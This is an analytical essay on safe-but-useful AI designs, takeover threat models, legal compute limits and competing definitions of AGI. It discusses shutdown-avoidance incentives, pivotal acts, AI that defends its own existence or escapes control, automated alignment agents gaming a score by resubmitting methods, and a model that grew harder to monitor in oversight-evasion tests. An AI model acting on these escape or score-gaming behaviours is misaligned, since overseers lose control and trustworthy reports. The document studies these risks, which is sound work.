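John Wentworth and David Lorell had already argued in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that an agent with gaps in its preferences has an incentive to fill them, and their objection applies to this proposal. If someone offers the cleaning robot L in exchange for S+, it may accept, since it has no preference between the two. If someone then offers S in exchange for L, it may accept again and end up with S, which is worse than the S+ it started with. The robot can avoid this by never taking an option worse than one it turned down earlier, as Thornley recommends. But after it gives up S+, this rule makes the robot refuse to swap L for S, just as if it preferred to keep running.

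Thornley can reply that the rule applies only after particular sequences of choices and still doesn't make the agent give up anything to influence the button. So the objection is not decisive, but a capable agent makes many choices, and nobody knows how often such sequences would arise. The button also helps only if people notice a problem in time to press it.

### What each design makes exact

| Design | What its designers can state exactly | What they have to assume or measure |
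|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | How the chance of training a dangerous predictor depends on C and R | The values of C and R |
| Quantilizer | How much choosing better actions can multiply the risk | The risk in the trusted distribution |
| Artificial stupidity | The limit on memory, speed or computing power | How that limit affects usefulness and danger |
| Shutdownable agent | How patience affects what an agent would pay to influence its shutdown | Whether training produces the intended preferences |

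None of these designs is a strong defence against misuse. A predictor can answer a poisoner's questions, and an agent that accepts shutdown will accept it from whoever controls the button. Artificial stupidity could help if it limited the dangerous skill itself. A quantilizer could help if harmful actions were rare in D, but not if its designers built D from what people do when someone asks them for a weapon.

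Only the quantilizer has a single setting, q, that affects both sides of the safe window in a known way. If h is the chance of disaster under D and H is the level people won't accept, the guarantee requires h/q < H, so q must be greater than h/H. With a risk of one in a million under D and a limit of one in 100,000, q must be above 0.1. On the bell curve, average quality is then less than 1.8 standard deviations above the average for D. If the job needs 2 standard deviations, the guarantee can't show that a safe window exists. Making D ten times safer would allow any q above 0.01, which includes values low enough for the same job.

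The designs can also support each other. A quantilizer needs a good estimate of what trustworthy people would do, which a Scientist AI should be able to provide. A Scientist AI used as a guardrail could also veto the riskiest actions before the quantilizer draws from the rest, which would lower h directly. But if the Scientist AI consistently underestimated one kind of danger, the error would distort both the trusted distribution and the check on it.

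## Whether limited systems would be enough

An AI that only answers questions might help cure a disease but do nothing to stop a rival company's dangerous agent. Whether limited systems are enough therefore depends on whether people want them for the benefits of AI or for protection from other people's AI.

### The benefits people want

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that people could have almost everything they want from AI without AGI. Under his proposal, companies would not combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. He points out that physics already has physicists, who need better tools more than they need an artificial colleague.

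Narrow systems can be excellent without much computation, which is part of the evidence that limited systems would be enough. AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that GPT-4 did. Designs between narrow and general are also possible. For example, a company could spend half its computing budget on a general model and the other half on making it superhuman at a few tasks. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's size could power 20 or 30 years of growth even if nobody trained a bigger one. But Aguirre concedes that some narrow jobs, such as driving, need broad knowledge, which is partly why self-driving cars took so long.

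Aguirre's tools have to be controllable, which means that people make the important decisions and any autonomy comes with a guarantee, meaning a probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Max Tegmark, Steve Omohundro and others have explored using mathematical proof to provide such guarantees, for example by proving that a person can always shut a program down. So far this works for short programs and simple properties. Even with a proof that the off switch works, the system could still talk a user out of pressing it. If tools are controllable by definition, it is trivially true that people can control them, and the remaining question is how much a controllable system can do.

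The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) similarly calls for AI that works with doctors and teachers instead of replacing them. It describes an experiment in which radiologists became less accurate when they used an AI diagnostic tool, although the tool outperformed two-thirds of radiologists. The article presents this as a warning against automation, but a hospital that cared only about accuracy might conclude that it should let the tool read the scans alone.

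### What a slower path would cost

Amodei argued the opposite in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), predicting that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. This requires AI that does all of a biologist's work, including choosing and directing the experiments. Aguirre replies that the world has millions of talented people whom AI could assist, but admits that cures would come later and calls this "a real cost".

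How much medicine would lose by relying on limited systems depends on what slows it down. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and six to test on patients. A tool that doubles the speed of discovery cuts the total from ten years to eight, while an autonomous researcher that speeds discovery up tenfold cuts it to 6.4. The difference is only 1.6 years because neither shortens the trials.

But autonomous systems could also run many more projects at once than human scientists can direct. A million AI researchers could start work on diseases that nobody has time to study now. Mythos 5's work on drug design suggests that general models can already do some of the work of directing research.

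A slower path to AGI could be worth taking even if the delay led to many deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If AGI would prevent half of those deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to 300 million deaths, or nearly 4% of the 8 billion people alive. Counting only those people, waiting saves lives if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by more than about four percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 10% should wait if waiting would cut it to below about 6%.

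Aguirre says that almost everyone would still get the benefits after a delay, but this gives too little weight to the people who wouldn't if the delay causes 300 million deaths. The comparison also assumes that waiting makes AI safer, and safety won't improve much if one careful company waits while the others continue.

### Why a weak system might protect nobody

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argues that no AI can be both too weak to be dangerous and strong enough to stop other people from building a dangerous one. A sponge is very safe, he writes, but building a sponge doesn't prevent another company from destroying the world six months later. His argument has five premises:

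1. The ability to build a world-destroying AI spreads. Two years after the leading developer has it, five others will.
2. Unless somebody stops them, at least one will build such an AI and fail to control it.
3. Stopping them takes a single very large act, which Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act.
4. People can't perform this act without advanced AI, or they could do it now.
5. Any AI that can perform it is also able to cause a catastrophe, and is safe only if its designers have successfully given it the right aims.

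His example of a pivotal act is burning all GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He doesn't advocate this, and offers it only as a slight overestimate of the power a pivotal act requires. In the notation of the safe window, if the purpose is to stop everyone else, U is so high that every system that reaches it has a hazard above H, unless its designers have solved the problem of giving it safe aims.

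The claim that dangerous abilities spread seems right, and they may spread in less than two years, since open-weight models are an estimated 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. But training a new frontier model takes hardware that is harder to obtain than software. According to Aguirre, one firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, makes the vast majority of the chips.

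The second premise can hold even if no developer is reckless. If six developers each have an independent 10% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one does is 47%. Yudkowsky thinks the chance for each is close to 100% with current methods. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) accepts that powerful AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, but finds Yudkowsky overconfident. He thinks researchers can learn a lot from experiments on weaker systems, and he expects such systems to transform science and engineering before any AI can overpower humanity with some new technology.

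Christiano mainly disagrees with the claim that one decisive act is needed. Well-behaved AI can speed up safety research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and use up the opportunities that a rogue system would need to grow. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% a year, and ten separate measures, none decisive alone, each remove a fifth of the remaining risk. The annual risk falls to 0.8¹⁰ × 10%, or about 1.1%, and the total risk over ten years falls from 65% to about 10%.

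Combining the ten measures works only if they fail independently. If all ten are useless against a system much smarter than their designers, together they give no protection in the case that worries Yudkowsky most. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* proposes replacing the pivotal act with an "AI defense system", which leaves open what form the protection takes. It adds that such a defence would still need AI that is both capable enough and safely designed. Giving up the single act therefore weakens the argument but doesn't refute it.

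The fourth premise is false if governments can agree to stop AI development. Yudkowsky accepts that a complete worldwide halt to progress in hardware and software would remove the time limit, but in 2022 he didn't expect one. Christiano agrees that this kind of coordination has often failed, but thinks it is much more likely to work than Yudkowsky's overall odds of survival imply. MIRI, where Yudkowsky works, now hopes for a political solution and is campaigning for one.

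Yudkowsky supports the fifth premise by arguing that abilities generalise, so nobody can build a system that drives red cars but not blue ones. The hacking results for Claude Mythos Preview fit this well, since the model became good at attack and defence together. The premise is most convincing for one system that has to outwit the whole world, and less convincing for systems that do smaller protective jobs under human direction. Two projects from 2026 show how much such systems can contribute.

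### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April, with partners including Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, to let defenders use Mythos Preview before attackers had anything as good (Anthropic, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities by late May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in June. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that Anthropic merged the project with another access programme in October.

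Repairs have been much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked it to slow down. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called the data fishy and criticised the company for withholding details. Anthropic had already said that publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers, and that maintainers customarily get 90 days to fix them.

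By November, most maintainers had had longer than that. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by a security company, counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record, only 217 of them labeled "fixed". Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl had rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

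Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, presents the 217 as the project's total number of fixes. That can't be right, because Mozilla alone had fixed more by May. Anthropic later reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, with 629 confirmed as patched (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). The two counts evidently use different definitions, but in both, maintainers have confirmed repairs for only a small share of the flaws.

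A more powerful model wouldn't necessarily help with this backlog, because people still have to check each report and install each patch. Companies that repair their own code are much faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's customers patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy. For much defensive work, a limited system with well-organised users may be more useful than a dangerous one whose users don't have time to read its reports.

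Glasswing is the kind of modest contribution Christiano has in mind, and it offers some protection against misuse. It is weaker evidence that limited systems are enough, because Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview without limiting its skills.

### Safety research by existing models

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI could do some safety research itself. They had Claude Opus 4.8, a model already sold to the public, try to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, power-seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users' false beliefs). Five copies of Claude worked on each problem. Each copy proposed a way to train the small model, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

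Three to five tests measured each problem. If a model scored b on a test before training and s afterwards, the method had closed a fraction

(s − b) / (1 − b)

of the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is the nth root of their product for n tests. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero. The agents therefore couldn't succeed by doing well on one test and ignoring another.

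For all ten problems, the agents' top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods continued to work on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas for seven of the problems from 28 experienced safety researchers. The agents beat the best human idea on each of the seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150.

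The comparison is biased in the agents' favour. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. But cheap, rapid trial and error is a real advantage of using AI for this work.

The most relevant result for protection against more powerful systems is that a weaker model improved a slightly stronger one's score on an automated safety audit. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 and raised its score to 65%, using about 2,400 training examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, after all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72%. However, the two models were close in ability, and nobody has shown that the method works across a large gap. The early version had also already had some safety training.

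Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an earlier experiment in which nine agents closed 97% of the performance gap to a model trained on correct answers, for about $18,000. That task also had a score to improve. An agent has no such score for a kind of failure nobody has thought to test for. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether their improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

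Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry about research that people can't easily check. Automated researchers might argue convincingly that the next model is safe while making a systematic error that neither people nor other AI systems notice. The developer would then go ahead more confidently without being any safer. Even on the measurable problems, the monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly resubmissions of an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score.

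Christiano thinks that checking research is far easier than producing it in almost every field. This is true of a software patch, which can be tested against the exploit it is meant to block, but less obviously true of a claim that a model has no hidden aims. For now, the evidence supports him on safety problems with good tests, which limited systems can already help to solve. That help may not come fast enough, because the same agents can also speed up work on making AI more powerful, where progress is often easier to measure.

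### Proposals for legal limits

If limited systems can provide most of the benefits but can't stop others from building unlimited ones, someone else has to. Several proposals give that job to governments.

*Keep the Future Human* would cap the computation used to train and run AI systems, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Nobody could use more than 10²⁷ FLOP to train a system or run one at more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A system running at that speed would take about 116 days to reach the number of operations allowed for training. Developers couldn't get around the training cap by using a huge model to train a small one, because the huge model's training would count too.

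Below the cap, developers of highly autonomous, general and capable systems would face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for any harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Victims could recover the full amount from any of the companies responsible, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably safe, or that it used at most a tenth of the permitted computation.

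Liability is a weak deterrent against catastrophes because a company can't pay more than it owns. A 1% chance of doing $100 trillion of damage is an expected loss of $1 trillion to the world, but a company worth $500 billion would expect to lose at most $5 billion and might decide that the gamble was worth it. Aguirre accepts that liability is the wrong way to prevent large-scale disasters. He also wants regulators to approve safety plans before anyone trains an AGI, and to require evidence that the risk is acceptably low before anyone releases it. His plan therefore permits AGI in principle, though he hopes few companies would try to meet the conditions.

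In the podcast episode *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, adds access limits to the list. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably.

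MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably cause human extinction, and that AI is unlikely to stay at human level for long. MIRI researchers therefore want AI development to stop earlier. In November 2025 they published a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and restrict research that could make such limits ineffective.

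| Proposal | What it would forbid | What it would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's plan | Systems above the computing caps, and AGI without evidence of safety | Narrow tools, expert systems that only answer questions, capable but limited assistants |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Superintelligence, until its two conditions hold | Everything less capable, apparently including AGI |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and some research | Existing AI applications and smaller training runs |

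All of the proposals would preserve AlphaFold and the chatbots people already use for everyday questions. They differ most over long research projects, which need breadth, skill and autonomy together. The statement would let companies keep improving agents for this work for some time, while MIRI's treaty would largely keep those agents at their current level.

### Could anyone enforce the limits?

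Chips are easier to control than software because they are scarce and physical. Aguirre proposes requiring clusters faster than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second to get regular permission from a remote authority to keep working. The authority could also check where a chip is by timing its replies. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to go there and back, so a chip that answers within a millisecond must be within 150 kilometres.

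A cluster just small enough to escape this rule would take about 32 years to perform 10²⁷ operations, so the rule works well for Aguirre's cap. The same cluster could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ in less than 12 days. Enforcing the stricter limit would mean monitoring far smaller groups of chips, which would be more intrusive and create more opportunities to cheat.

Better software would weaken any fixed cap on computation. Aguirre cites a study that found that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for general models, after five years a developer could do with 10²⁵ FLOP what had once taken 10²⁷. The authority would have to keep lowering the cap, and the unmonitored cluster could then reach it in about four months. This is why MIRI would restrict research as well as hardware, although ideas are much harder to inspect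 than data centres.

Caps on computation also do little about dangerous narrow systems. The program that proposed VX and thousands of other toxic molecules ran on a 2015 Mac. Governments would still need rules about access and laboratory supplies to address that kind of misuse.

### Competition between countries

A common objection is that if one country stops, its rivals will build the dangerous system anyway. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of his essay, Aguirre answers that a race can end in only four ways: the racers agree to stop or someone makes them, one of them wins and disables the rest, they destroy each other's ability to continue, or they all reach superintelligence at about the same time. Reaching it first isn't enough to win, because the leader still has to stop everyone else. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to be disabled might attack first.

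Whether stopping is rational depends partly on how likely each country thinks it is to lose control. Suppose two countries each value mutual restraint at 3. A country that builds AGI alone and controls it gets 4, and its rival gets 0. If both build it and keep control, each gets 1. If at least one country builds it, there is a probability p that someone loses control, in which case both get −10.

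| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | −10p |
| Build | 4 − 14p | 1 − 11p |

When the rival holds back, building is better only if 4 − 14p is more than 3, which means p is below about 7%. A government that thinks the risk is higher has no reason to break the agreement. But when the rival builds, building is better for any p below 100%, because holding back no longer prevents the catastrophe. Two governments that both put the risk above 7% could therefore keep a treaty if each could verify it, but would race if neither could. The result would change if a second project made losing control much more likely, because holding back would then still reduce the risk.

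This gives treaties a better chance than the objection suggests, but their success depends heavily on monitoring and on governments agreeing about the danger. If one government thinks p is 2% and the other thinks it is 20%, only the second wants to stop.

### Drawing the line

Aguirre wants precise definitions for anything the law bans outright, but accepts grey areas in what regulators manage. A limit on FLOP is precise, but computation is only a rough guide to capability, and capability is only a rough guide to danger. "Superintelligence" is closer to what people fear, but a court would struggle to tell whether an unfinished training run would produce it.

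The tests for Aguirre's three properties are even vaguer. A system counts as strongly autonomous if it can do many-step tasks without much supervision, and as strongly intelligent if it matches human experts at what it does best. By that standard, the agents that OpenAI's researchers used in October 2026 arguably had all three properties. When Aguirre published the plan in March 2025, he was mostly asking companies not to build such systems. Regulators applying it today might have to make companies justify or withdraw systems that much of the companies' own research depends on.

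One reply is that laws often draw arbitrary lines. No particular speed separates safe from dangerous driving, but speed limits still save lives. A government that is unsure where AI becomes dangerous can set the limit well below its best guess, which is roughly what MIRI recommends. But that limit also forbids some systems that would have been useful and safe.

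## What the dilemma does to definitions of AGI

A law banning AGI and the claim that any AGI must be dangerous both need a definition of AGI. Researchers and companies have defined AGI by the paid work a system can do, by how many tasks it does well, and by how its abilities compare with a person's. Others avoid the term and classify systems by their effect on the world. A system can meet one of these criteria but not another, often for reasons unrelated to danger.

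### Economic output

In its charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition requires autonomy, so a system that gave better advice than any professional but left every action to its users wouldn't qualify.

"Most" could refer to most jobs, most hours or most wages. If nursing and plumbing count, the system needs a robot body. Whether a system qualifies as AGI can also change while the system stays the same. Suppose office work is worth $60 trillion a year and all other work $40 trillion (invented figures), and an AI outperforms people at all office work. It qualifies because office work makes up 60% of the total value. If competition between AI companies then cuts the price of office work by 90%, and people buy the same amount, office work is worth only $6 trillion out of $46 trillion, or 13%. The AI no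 longer qualifies, though it is as capable and as dangerous as before.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, object that a definition based on economic value seems to require someone to deploy the system. A developer might have a system that could do most jobs but keep it in the laboratory for legal or ethical reasons. Regulators would want to know about such a system, because it could be dangerous before it earned any money.

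OpenAI also has a looser definition. *Our vision for the future of AGI*, on its website, describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which leaves out autonomy and work.

### Breadth and level of performance

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, rate a system's generality and its performance separately. A system is either narrow or general, and its performance has one of five levels:

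- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult.
- Expert: at least as good as the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
- Exceptional: at least as good as the 99th percentile.
- Superhuman: better than every human.

A general system is rated at a level if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, and it doesn't need a body. In September 2023 the paper rated ChatGPT as Emerging AGI and found no public system that was Competent AGI, the level that best fits many older definitions. The definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to Exceptional AGI.

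Competent AGI would be more remarkable than its name suggests. If skills were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median at ten skills, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Real skills are related, which raises that share, but Morris and colleagues compare the system only with people who already have each skill, and hardly anyone is a trained lawyer, programmer and virologist at once. An attacker who would otherwise have to recruit a team could get much of the team's knowledge from a single system that is only Competent.

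A system needs to reach a given level on only most tasks to earn that rating. Two Competent AGIs could therefore have the same rating even if one excelled at virology and the other had no skill in it. Morris and colleagues recognise this problem and warn that the order in which a system acquires skills may matter for safety, for example if it learns a lot of chemical engineering before it is any good at ethical reasoning.

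The scheme rates autonomy separately, describing how people and the system work together. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, praises the scheme for making autonomy's role clear but criticizes the lack of an independent procedure for choosing the benchmarks or revising the levels. Both remain tied to Google DeepMind, which builds some of the models that the levels would rate.

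### Human cognitive abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. It divides cognition into ten abilities, starting from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of research on human ability tests. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system that scores all 100 is an AGI.

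| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The paper describes the tasks with examples, and people grade a system by hand using the best tests they have. To earn points for storing memories, for instance, a system might have to recall the plot of a film that its user showed it last weekend. Developers often work around weak memory by giving a model a very long prompt. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "contortions" and say they make a system look more general than it is.

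Adding up the points can hide a serious weakness. According to the paper, a system with 90 points could be unable to form any lasting memories. The geometric mean would expose this weakness because it falls to zero if any one score is zero, but GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both have scored zero, with no sign of the progress between them. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total.

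The test covers very little that is dangerous. Its knowledge questions concern things that most well-educated people know, so a system could score 100 with no more virology than a history teacher. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore define several dangerous kinds of AI separately, and note that these could arrive before or after AGI:

- Pandemic AI can engineer and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic.
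- Cyberwarfare AI can design and carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Self-Sustaining AI can operate indefinitely by itself, acquire resources and defend its existence.
- Recursive AI can do all the research needed to create much more advanced AI, without human help.

### Effect on the world

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI to give background for a charitable funder's plan to make AI risk a priority. The term roughly means AI that causes a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A more detailed definition gives three ways an AI could qualify. It could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that causes such a change. It could do the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs or wages in 2016, at about the same cost as people. Or it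 could directly cause such a change, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might.

Karnofsky meant the term "transformative AI" to cover more than AGI. An AI that could only read papers, propose hypotheses and design experiments might speed up science enough to transform the world, even if it lacked many human abilities.

Defining a system by its effects makes it hard to classify in advance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, point out that generality alone doesn't transform a society. A technology also has to keep improving, spread throughout the economy and lead to further inventions, all of which depend partly on the people using it. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019) notes that people disagree about how large the change must be. Some mean a change like the one electricity brought, and others mean something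 far more drastic.

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch and Krueger (2020) call an AI system prepotent if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and no group of people could halt or reverse the transformation, even if everyone agreed to try. All prepotent AI is therefore transformative, but people could still stop some transformative AI.

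A prepotent system needn't be generally intelligent. It might be very good only at research and engineering, at manipulating nations, or at copying itself faster than people can respond. Critch and Krueger compare the last case to a virus, which can kill a far more intelligent animal because it only has to get past the immune system.

Critch and Krueger conclude that a prepotent AI would probably make the Earth uninhabitable unless its developers took great care to prevent this, though they don't treat such a system as fatal by definition. People need oxygen, water, food and a narrow range of temperatures, and machines don't, so most large changes to the planet would be bad for us. A developer also can't test for prepotence by deploying the system and seeing whether anyone can stop it.

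### Three invented systems

To see how the definitions differ, consider three systems that nobody has built:

- The designer is better than any human at designing pathogens and can't do anything else.
- The adviser answers written questions on every subject, including virology, better than 99% of specialists. It can learn a new skill from a written explanation, but it can't see, hear or take any action.
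- The researcher is as skilled as the adviser and can also see, hear and remember. It chooses its own projects and works on them for months without asking for approval.

| Test | Designer | Adviser | Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI in OpenAI's charter | No | No | Yes, unless physical work counts |
| "Generally smarter than humans" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Levels of AGI | Superhuman, but narrow | Exceptional AGI, little autonomy | Exceptional AGI, high autonomy |
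| Score for human cognitive abilities | Very low | At most 72 | Near 100 |
| Transformative AI | Only if its use changed history | Yes, if its advice sped up science enough | Probably |
| Prepotent AI | Unclear | Only if it could manipulate nations | Yes, if nobody could stop its work |
| Could help someone start a pandemic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Could escape human control | No | Unlikely | Yes |

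The designer isn't an AGI under any of the definitions, yet a terrorist with a good laboratory might prefer it to the other two. It isn't strictly a Pandemic AI either, because its user has to produce the pathogen. A definition meant to identify dangerous systems has to account for what people can add to them.

Whether the designer is prepotent depends on who is held responsible for its effects. If a terrorist used the designer to start an unstoppable pandemic, one could say that either the designer or the terrorist changed the world. Critch and Krueger leave open a similar question, whether a system that builds a destructive system has itself caused the destruction.

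The adviser's results depend on details that hardly affect the danger of misuse. It fails the test in OpenAI's charter because it can't act. On the test of human abilities, it loses all 20 points for vision and hearing, and the 8 of the 10 working memory points that involve sounds or images. It can therefore score at most 72, however good its advice on viruses is. Morris and colleagues would call the same system an Exceptional AGI.

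The definitions agree most about the researcher, which is also the only one of the three that people could easily lose control of. The researcher fits the strong claim that the properties that make a system an AGI also make it dangerous.

Suppose the adviser's developer removes its knowledge of virology and hacking, and most of its other skills survive. It would still be an AGI on Morris and colleagues' scale, which only requires it to do well at most tasks, but it would be much less useful to an attacker. Removing skill at hacking is very hard in practice, but the meaning of "AGI" doesn't rule it out.

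### Making danger part of the meaning

If someone defines AGI as AI that could overpower humanity, a harmless AGI is impossible by definition, just as a harmless poison is. Engineers might still build a system that does all the useful work people wanted from AGI without being able to overpower anyone, but it wouldn't count as AGI under that definition.

The definition therefore can't rule out a safe window, because usefulness depends on the work people want done, whatever they call the system.

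By definition, people can't stop a prepotent AI, so prepotence does involve a kind of danger. Critch and Krueger ask why people shouldn't build highly beneficial AI that isn't prepotent. They don't use the definition to argue that powerful AI must be uncontrollable.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous". Autonomy isn't the same as danger, but including it in the definition can cause a similar confusion. Under the charter, no AGI can be a mere tool, simply because of those two words. That doesn't mean a tool couldn't do most of what people want from an AGI.

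If danger isn't part of the definition of AGI, only evidence can show how closely the two go together, and a test for AGI provides little of it. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that calling a system an AGI is meaningless until someone specifies the tasks, how common each one is, how to score performance, and how much time, computing power and outside help the system gets. The simplest measure of generality is then the average score over all tasks, weighted by how common each task is.

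An average of this kind barely changes when a system gains a rare skill. If one task in a million involves designing a pathogen, a system that goes from always failing at it to always succeeding raises its average by only 0.0001 percentage points, though the danger it poses might go from negligible to catastrophic. Giving the dangerous task more weight would help, but the test would then measure danger as much as generality.

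Majumdar also proves that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can change whether a system counts as an AGI. For example, if a system must succeed on 95% of tasks and succeeds on 95.1%, it will no longer qualify if the share of tasks it can't do rises by 0.2 percentage points. The paper also proves that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is an AGI. But people can still estimate how often a particular system succeeds by testing it on a large sample of tasks.

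General models have tended to gain dangerous knowledge as they improved, so a high score is some evidence of danger and a good reason to test a model for specific dangerous skills. But a low score doesn't justify skipping those tests, as the designer shows.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people could decide for themselves whether it was an AGI, and added, "I think we're there" (Constantin, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026). He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

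Within days Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, and 400,000 more were on the way. TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares ‘AGI has arrived’* noted that he had said this before and suggested that he might be trying to sell chips.

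OpenAI made no official declaration of AGI. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, points out that Brockman was making a claim about history, that people may one day look back on Astra as the start of an era. He didn't say that OpenAI had tested Astra for AGI and that it had passed.

Brockman's opinion is hard to prove or refute if AGI means being "generally smarter than humans", but he was probably wrong by the definition in OpenAI's charter. Bauschard finds no public evidence that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and calls it "proto-AGI". In October, OpenAI estimated that its agents, without help, still failed at more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

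Test scores didn't settle the argument either. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% under one set-up and 99.9% under another. A sceptic can cite the lower score to argue that Astra still can't cope with new situations as well as people do, while an enthusiast can reply that the higher score is nearly perfect. Majumdar's conditions would prevent this sort of dispute, because anyone claiming that Astra was an AGI would first have to say which set-up counts. Even a perfect score would show only that a system learns unfamiliar games well, not that it can do most jobs.

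The argument about the word also had little to do with how OpenAI handled Astra's risks. The company had rated the model "critical" for cybersecurity, which means it might find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI slowed the release for more safety testing and limited access to the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. It also admitted that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether the model could evade oversight, and Fried reports that the company called this decline serious. These problems would be just as serious if everyone agreed that Astra wasn't an AGI.

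Astra's release also doesn't refute people who warned that AGI could be catastrophic, because most of them had in mind something much more capable than a model that counts as AGI only under a loose definition. For the same reason, they can't use Brockman's remark as proof that the system they fear has arrived.

### The Microsoft clause

For several years the meaning of "AGI" also mattered commercially. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI in return for rights to its technology, but those rights excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved it. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration.

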